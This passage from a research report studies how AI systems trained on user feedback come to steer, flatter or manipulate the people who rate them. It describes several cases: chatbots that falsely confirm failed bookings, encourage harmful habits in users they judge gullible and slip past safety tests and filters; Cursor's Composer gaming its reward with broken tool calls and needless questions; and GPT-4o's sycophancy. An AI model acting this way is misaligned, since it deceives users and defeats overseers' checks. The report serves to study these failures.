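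Population-based training, though, produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when its horizon is no longer than the agents' own. The cause here is a correlation between an agent's policy and its situation. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it is probably now receiving the benefits of that earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues work through a case in which defecting raises an agent's reward on the current step but lowers it on the next. Five agents start by cooperating, and all earn 0. Agent 1 switches to defecting and earns 1/2, the best score, so the method replaces agent 2 with a copy of agent 1. On the next step, agent 2 defects and earns 1/2 because it had previously cooperated, while agent 1 earns −1/2 because of its earlier defection. The method therefore replaces agent 1 with a copy of agent 2, swapping one defector for another.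 Both have now defected, and if they defect again they will earn less than the three agents that kept cooperating.

The correlation can mislead an algorithm that has no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, the estimate is the average reward the action has brought so far. If the agent had cooperated on the previous step half the time, whatever it did now, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and it would learn to defect. But its choices come in runs. It mostly gets 0 for cooperating during a run of cooperation and −1/2 for defecting during a run of defection, so the averages largely compare cooperating after cooperation with defecting after defection.

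The agent occasionally tries defecting and earns 1/2, which raises its estimate for defection. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperation, the agent switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 once more and then −1/2 repeatedly, until the estimate for defection falls and it goes back to cooperating. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, with the two estimates almost equal.

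In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, only 10 agents mostly cooperated. Krueger and colleagues also had to give each agent an artificial memory of having defected and lost 1/2, and to start it off as if it had just cooperated. Without these starting conditions, the agents always learned to defect. Where agents did learn to cooperate, they kept cooperating even in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee a myopic learner, but it gives no reason to think such failures are common.

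### The news recommender

The third experiment simulates a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Readers return more often if the top article interests them, and seeing an article always increases their interest in that topic. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 copies at a time, with and without population-based training.

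Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that the audience changes whatever the recommender does, and the experiment measures how much selection adds to that change. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests changed sooner and further, and the mix of readers shifted faster, typically until only one type was left after a few hundred steps. Better recommendations might explain part of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change in the audience above 60% accuracy but less below it, perhaps because weak predictors can't find the incentive even when selection reveals it.

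Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". The results appeared only when the mix of readers was roughly even at the start and the audience's membership changed faster than its tastes.

### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates several learners through several copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates in one copy has moved on before the benefit arrives, and the next learner receives it instead. Because population-based training compares learners with each other, the one that cooperated now falls behind.

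This brought unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both unit tests. With Q-learning, it kept any mostly cooperative agents from appearing. The exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in the recommender. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience changed under population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning without it. Krueger and colleagues had expected trouble because the copies of the news site drift apart as their audiences change, and a recommender that suits one audience may not suit the next. Real offices differ from the start, so the recommender is probably the better guide to how well context swapping would work in them.

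Another obstacle is that rotation makes sense only while different versions of the assistant compete. In a commercial product where one model serves every office, it achieves nothing, because the assistant that receives the benefit has the same weights as the one that took the loss to produce it.

These experiments are six years old, and their agents were tiny. Nobody appears to have repeated them on a large language model that keeps learning after deployment. A fair test would be difficult, since a model trained on human writing might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma just because people often do. The test would need to train the model on myopic rewards and check whether cooperation grew.

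### Retraining and choosing between checkpoints

Both mechanisms have counterparts in the way companies update products. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) distinguishes between changing a model's parameters and deploying the changed model. Only deployment shifts the data used in the next round of training. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, distinguishes *learning*, in which a model fits the population as it is, from *steering*, in which it changes the population. A company that retrains on its own users' ratings may steer those users even if it intends only to learn.

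Suppose the assistant flatters users in one office but not in another. Flattery does not raise the rating of any single draft, but over the months it has made the first office more lenient, so that 75% of drafts there get a thumbs-up, compared with 60% in the second office. The company pools equal numbers of drafts from the two offices and trains the next version to imitate those with a thumbs-up. Flattery appears in half of all the drafts but in about 56% of the approved ones, so the next version will tend to flatter more, even though no step in the process took later ratings into account. The same error occurred with Q-learning in the game, and comparing drafts only with others written for the same users at about the same time would largely avoid it.

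The other mechanism is selection over a longer span, which happens when developers choose which *checkpoint*, or saved version of the weights, to release. Suppose the company gives two checkpoints to separate groups of users for four weeks. The plain one gets a thumbs-up on 60% of its drafts each week. The other one flatters, which puts people off at first, and it scores 58% in the first week and 66% in each of the next three. A one-week trial would favour the plain checkpoint, but over four weeks the flattering one averages 64%. Choosing between checkpoints this way extends the incentivized episode to four weeks, even if every update to the weights used only same-day ratings. If the company instead moved users between the two checkpoints every day, flattery would raise later ratings for both, but only the flattering checkpoint would get the lower ratings from users it put off.

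Carlsmith gives a similar example, which he credits to Mark Xu. A thousand agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep whichever does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. Carlsmith expects selection by such outer loops to be much weaker than the updates themselves. One such loop is "grad student descent", in which researchers try different algorithms and keep the ones that work. He considers it weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely models are to scheme.

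He is surely right about a single choice. Picking one agent out of a thousand supplies at most about ten bits of information, while training adjusts every weight many times over. But if ordinary variation between checkpoints already produces a flattering assistant, selection only has to pick it. Selection can also be repeated often, since a product that releases a version every five hours can select about 1,750 times a year. How much this matters depends on how each release is chosen. Rejecting a candidate that fails a test selects far more weakly than running several candidates against each other and keeping the one with the best ratings.

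Developers' choices can also counteract the bad habits that training encourages. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that developers look at evidence that training never used, such as separate test results or their own impressions from talking to the model. A checkpoint that won its reward by cheating may fail those tests, in which case developers reject it even though training favoured it. This works only if the problem is visible. Anders (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, expects this kind of selection to favour models that seek reward beyond the episode and behave well to protect that goal.

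## Steering a goal that is still being learned

A company that doesn't trust ratings as a goal could instead have its office assistant learn what users want and pursue that. Ratings, corrections and answers to questions would then be evidence about the goal. Developers usually do this in two stages, first learning a reward function from people's judgements and then training a policy to maximise it. An assistant that keeps learning does both at once. It acts on its current estimate of the goal, and its actions affect the evidence it receives next.

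Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the company wants detailed reports or short ones, and short ones are easier to do well. The finance director would ask for detail and the head of sales for brevity. If the first answer settles the question, the assistant can expect a higher score by asking the head of sales. It would then have picked its own goal without breaking into anything or lying.

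*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent can steer a goal it is still learning. The paper calls the setting "one life" because the agent has no separate learning stage before its actions start to count.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

In their model, the agent takes $n$ actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete record is a history, $h_n$. A *learning process* $\rho$ is a rule that turns each history into probabilities for the candidate reward functions, written $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. The agent also has prior beliefs $\xi$ about its environment. It chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises its expected reward under whichever function it ends up with:

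$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

The history determines both the scoring function and the score it gives. A policy can therefore raise $V$ either by achieving more or by steering towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

In the paper's running example, a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the first answer as final. The banker reward function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10, and the doctor function $R_D$ gives 1. A child who knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" gets more reward by asking the mother.

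A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy can change the expected reward function. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$ be the average of the candidate functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$ onwards, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Ordinary evidence works like this. Looking at a tossed coin will make you certain of heads or of tails, but you can't expect in advance that looking will favour heads. Turning the coin over by hand is another matter, as *Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the 2020 paper, points out.

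*Uninfluenceable* is the stronger condition. It requires that the right reward function depend on some fact about the environment $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not alter. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The child's beliefs about the parents determine which conditions hold.

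| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father does | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on which career is a toss-up | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate toss-up | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the child can't make either career more likely by choosing which parent to ask, because both parents are equally likely to name it. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides the career. No fact about that world determines which career is right, so no rule $\eta$ exists.

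### How close the two conditions are

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that can only discover the reward function can't shift its expected value. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal policies.

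With the separate toss-ups, they assign the function $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ to the world where both parents say "banker", and an even mixture of the two careers to the worlds where the parents disagree. A child who hears "banker" from either parent is equally likely to be in the first world or in one where the other parent disagrees, and the average is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B$$

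as required. Nobody would describe a career in terms of one and a half bankers minus half a doctor, so the equivalence is more algebraic than practical.

A process that is unriggable only because the odds happen to match is also fragile. In the follow-up post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, the child finds one parent's diary before asking anyone. If the diary suggests that the mother favours banking, the odds no longer match and the process becomes riggable. If the parents had settled on a career together, the diary would change the child's expectations of both answers equally. An office assistant reads its users' email all day, so a process that relies on matching odds is unlikely to stay unriggable.

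Even without a diary, an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and it then gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping them, because it then gets its reward when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

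### Refusing to learn, and paying to learn nothing

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every reward function it might adopt. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. Suppose that asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking her yields $10 - 1 = 9$ and asking him yields 1, so the child asks her. But asking the father would have yielded 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward function.

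They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way, and that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do so. Relabelling keeps the rule that links histories to candidate reward functions but substitutes different candidates, in a way that preserves weighted averages. A riggable system therefore doesn't necessarily sacrifice reward with its present candidates, but nothing in the way it learns prevents this if the candidates change.

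They built a grid of twelve squares to see these effects in a learning agent. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Entering a parent's square counts as asking that parent, and an agent that has asked neither gives each career a probability of one half. For comparison, a second agent treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asks her, and the experimenters take her answer as the true goal.

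| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Reward by its own count | Reward by the true goal | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer a separate toss-up | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

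In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it walks over and asks her because only asking moves its goal fully to banking. In the second, it refuses to learn by not asking either parent. Both would say "doctor", but until it asks, half of the banker's 10 points still count. The office assistant would be doing the same if it put off the meeting because it could tell from a manager's emails that she was about to rule out short reports.

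The agents learned these habits by Q-learning, over repeated episodes of at most ten steps, so this is evidence that the incentive exists and that an ordinary algorithm can find it. But the world had only 36 states, and the experimenters had built the agent's shifting estimate of its goal directly into its score. The experiment doesn't show whether a large model would learn to avoid questions.

### Why ordinary products would be riggable

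A learning process can be unsafe even if it involves careful investigation. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death by questioning two guards, one of whom always lies. A sensible-looking method is to identify the honest guard and accept that guard's answer. But if the AI becomes almost sure that the honest guard will say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it gains by never asking or by forcing the guard to say "death". Asking a randomly chosen guard and accepting the answer counts as proper learning, although the AI may learn the wrong answer.

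A small change in an agent's abilities can also determine whether it can rig the test it is rewarded on. The forum post *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward by admitting users who know a password. If the bot can only ask for the password, it can't rig the test. If it can write anything, as any assistant built on a language model can, it earns the most by telling everyone the password first.

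Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for continual learning, because one of its main attractions is that people can correct the system during use. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers would have to specify in advance what counts as evidence about the goal, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

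Even a learning process that met both conditions would not protect people from manipulation. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* considers an agent whose reward function is always, and with certainty, the amount that its teacher smiles. The process is unriggable because no action can change that function, but the agent could still drug the teacher to make them smile. The two conditions protect the choice of reward function but don't limit what the agent may do to the people that function refers to.

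### When people really do change their minds

So far, this report has assumed that what people want is fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, the person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times, and the designer has to choose which of these scores count.

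The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. One exposure makes him a believer, who scores seeing more of them at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

**Current preferences.** The designer could score each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, maximising $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$. Over two steps, converting him yields $-100 + 100 = 0$, against 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it yields 100 against 30, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change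 than without it, every optimal policy brings about the change once the horizon is long enough. The break-even calculation is the same as for the ratings log.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$, protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, the system keeps him a believer and converts him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining may not help, since Bob will restate his preference for conspiracy theories if he still believes in them.

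Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also give a system an incentive to change that person. In an example Carroll and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

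**Final preferences.** People often judge better in hindsight, so the designer might let Bob score the whole interaction at the end. This gives the system the most freedom to influence him. Even with a horizon of one step, it converts him, because he gives the score after the system has changed his preferences.

In one cooking game, a robot can gain by interfering with a person in opposite ways, depending on whether it is judged by the person's current or initial preferences. The person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three deliveries of onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoys carrying onions gets more enjoyment per soup. Suppose the person starts out preferring to carry plates. If the robot is judged by current preferences, it gains by blocking the plates until the person switches to onions. Judging it by initial preferences instead gives it a reason to keep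 the person away from the onions, in case they start to enjoy carrying them.

### Rules that try to avoid the choice

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. One uses the preferences that the person would have had without the system. Another uses current preferences but forbids any policy that alters how those preferences develop. A third, *ParetoUD*, allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing:

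$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. ParetoUD picks one of the policies that pass, such that no other passing policy does better under one reward function without doing worse under another.

| Whose preferences count | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek |
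|---|---|---|
| Current | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Final | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Current, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| All of them (ParetoUD) | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

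The two rules that harm neither man work by taking no action. Inaction would be a poor result for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change. ParetoUD does permit influence that every version of the person would welcome, but it forbids any influence that even one version would object to.

Carroll and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a better formula would help. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, and once energised, she scores it at 100. These numbers are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. If they are right, the model leaves out something that distinguishes the cases, such as how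 the change came about.

Adding up scores from different selves assumes a common scale, and nobody has shown how to find one. Someone might object that if conversion were really so bad for Bob, his natural self should score it far below −100, low enough to outweigh all the later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each self would keep adjusting its scores to outweigh the other's.

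*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on people's judgements about allocating kidneys, argues that developers need to know the mechanism behind a change in someone's preferences before deciding whether an AI should follow it. A later answer may reflect a settled view, or less thought than the person gave the first time. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* proposes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, but both requirements are hard to turn into a reward function.

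*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how much a system can change a person's preferences. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the total difference over a period and the change at each step. This would rule out a system that converted Bob overnight but still allow a tutor some influence. But the caps apply equally to good and bad influence, and somebody has to choose the baseline. If a company has used an assistant for years, it may be hard to say what the staff would have come to want without it.

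## Learning to manipulate the people who give the feedback

Bob's example shows when changing a person would raise reward, but not whether training would teach a real chatbot to do it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded bad behaviour.

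### Training on simulated users

Most of their results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They also trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations, divided among four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Support for a temptation, such as drinking or theft | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
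| Booking-assistance | News of a successful booking (the booking tool always fails, but the user can't see this) | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | Conversation after trying something harmful, which feels good at first | To leave out the risks, so that the user tries it |
| Political-questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, Williams and colleagues collected conversations with the current version of the chatbot. They treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. KTO doesn't need comparisons between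 two answers to the same message, which companies rarely get from users. The updated chatbot talked to more users, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising.

The original chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, and this method finds new behaviour only through random variation in the replies. Yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The chatbot probably didn't have to try anything extreme for this to happen, which would answer Pope's objection that training can't push a system towards something it never tries. A reply slightly more sympathetic to a user's craving could earn a slightly better rating, and the next round would then start from a chatbot more inclined to reply that way.

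Action-advice comes closest to the incentive that earlier sections describe, because the chatbot's first message affects a later rating. In one conversation, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained chatbot replies that one dose won't make much difference. The patient skips it, reports feeling wonderful and rates the rest of the conversation highly. Training scored the two turns together, so the high rating also reinforced the bad advice.

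Real booking tools sometimes work, and real users sometimes regret taking bad advice, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in a product. Simulated users also have quirks. *LOGIGEN*, a 2026 paper on training agents, found that an agent can learn to exploit the particular language model that plays the user, so that its reward rises while its competence at the task falls. The paper recommends more varied simulated users. Some of what Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned may also exploit such quirks. But the false booking confirmation doesn't depend on them, since it would also please a real customer who couldn't see the error.

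There is less evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks when a model was trained on human annotators' judgements. Williams and colleagues expect ordinary users to be easier to manipulate than annotators, because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its work but may have a lot about a user.

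### Picking out the susceptible users

Williams and colleagues split the therapy-talk users into two groups because many people who talk to a chatbot about their drinking would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse. *Gameable* users rewarded encouragement of their bad habits, and the others rewarded sound advice. Each conversation included a note about the user, similar to what a commercial chatbot's memory feature provides. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

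Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and reserve its harmful behaviour for them. One test used two versions of a note about Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. When the note described him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to help him explore them. When the note described him as believing the chatbot is infallible, it told him to shout more often.

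Some arithmetic shows why so small a group can matter. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everybody would change the average rating by

$$0.02 \times 3 - 0.98 \times 3 = -2.88$$

Encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.06. The gain is tiny, but no low ratings offset it, because the other 98% of users never see the behaviour.

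The share of users who are gameable matters much more when the chatbot isn't sure whether it is talking to one. With these numbers, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. A note about the user's gullibility can be that strong, but a turn of phrase usually isn't.

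Williams and colleagues tested weaker clues, but with half of the users gameable, which makes the problem far easier. The chatbot learned faster when the note differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, than when it described their character. The two hardest versions had no note, so the chatbot had to rely on subtle differences between messages or on how the user responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with other users. These results don't show whether it could identify a 2% minority from such faint clues.

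### Why tests and filters missed it

Developers usually test models on standard sets of questions. Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbots two such tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged, even when every user was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbots scored the same as the original model.

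The test questions contained no notes about gullible users, so they didn't trigger the behaviour. Researchers call a hidden response to a particular cue a *backdoor*. An attacker usually plants one, but here it arose from the ratings alone. Sampling real conversations isn't a reliable way to detect it either. In a random sample of 100, only about two would involve a gameable user, and a reviewer might attribute two bad replies to chance.

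Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour, first by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk. But they did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

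The other approach used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, whatever rating the user had given them. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking after the tool had failed. One user had wondered whether subtitles would be tiring at a film festival. The chatbot agreed that they could be and suggested trying a short film before paying for a weekend pass. Nothing in that reply is false, and a reviewer who hadn't seen the error message would probably think it considerate. It is arguably worse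 for the user than a false claim of success, because users would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist but may never learn why the chatbot discouraged them from booking.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. It trained on borderline replies that the filter had passed, and generalized from them to replies that the filter would have rejected. A filter can therefore judge individual conversations fairly accurately and still fail to control what the chatbot learns from the ones it passes.

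This evidence doesn't establish what the chatbot was aiming at. Williams and colleagues let some of their models reason privately in writing before answering. A few passages read like deliberate strategy, but in most the model rationalised, arguing that the advice it was about to give was good for the user, which they call "RL-induced motivated reasoning". A model that reasons this way could manipulate people without any explicit plan to raise its ratings, and a monitor that searched for such a plan would miss the manipulation.

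### Retraining on working programmers

Cursor trains its Composer model on the reactions of real programmers, as often as every five hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor's software records how programmers respond to Composer's work and converts this into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Cursor calculates new weights from the rewards and releases the updated model if its tests show no serious decline.

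The speed helps keep the training data current. The feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data, and that data should come from the version that Cursor is about to update. Data from earlier versions would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or the size of the trial, but the gains are modest and plausible, and programmers care about these measures.

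Composer also learned two ways around its reward. The first used invalid calls to the tools that Composer needs to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a broken call counts as 0. An honest attempt then earns an average of −0.6 on a task where Composer succeeds one time in five, and +0.8 on a task where it succeeds nine times in ten. The policy that earns the most reward therefore breaks the call only on hard tasks. Training never rewards the broken calls directly, but each update that makes honest failures less likely has to make something else more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

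The other trick Composer learned was to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. This was harder to recognise because it looked like politeness. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it receives no penalty for code it hasn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never penalised it for asking too many questions. The share of responses containing edits fell, and would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the new formula.

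In both cases Composer exploited the rule that turns behaviour into reward, without changing the programmers' judgement. They would still have been annoyed by a broken tool call or a pointless question, but the rule didn't count that annoyance properly. Both tricks are therefore reward hacking rather than user manipulation. Composer used them selectively, but this doesn't show that it had a goal of avoiding penalties, since ordinary updates would also produce a habit of using them when there were signs of difficulty.

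Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. They treat each attempted hack as a bug report. This is persuasive for hacks that users dislike or that show up in a chart, but much less so for hacks that please people. If Composer learned to write code that looked right on the day but failed six months later, users might keep more of its edits and fewer might complain at first. Cursor would then measure an improvement.

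### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it had become sycophantic. GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

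OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report how much each change had contributed.

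The update passed its tests because none of those required for release measured sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems. The broader tests of behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But such trials judge a model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the trial.

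Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable test results and happy users, and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night, to reduce the worst effects, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its quantitative results are good.

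OpenAI could recover quickly because it had kept the old weights and because users noticed the change. Users might never notice if a model became slightly more flattering with each of several hundred small updates.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the rollback, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later resent. But, as in Bob's case, a longer horizon can also give a system an incentive to change what satisfies people.

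### Meta keeps thumbs-up out of reinforcement learning

Meta faced a related problem with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much, and seven of those eight versions raised it in week-long trials.

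The team trained small models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These predictors were poor rewards, despite their apparent convenience, because their scores reflected when people tend to give ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so the predictor gave high scores to flattery. They also tend to wait for the final answer rather than rate a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long-winded replies over questions.

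Composer learned to ask too many questions, while Meta's predictor undervalued questions, though both signals came from real users. The biases were opposite because of details in how each company turned user behaviour into a score. A scoring rule that works for one product may therefore not work for another, even when both aim to satisfy their users.

Nie and colleagues chose not to use these predictors as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They use them only to help rank candidate replies, then train the next version to imitate the best-ranked ones. This applies less optimization pressure, but the next version can still learn some of the same bias.

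Under heavier pressure, version 12 learned to score well with Meta's main reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer, without satisfying the people themselves. The reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. When people tried version 12, their depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

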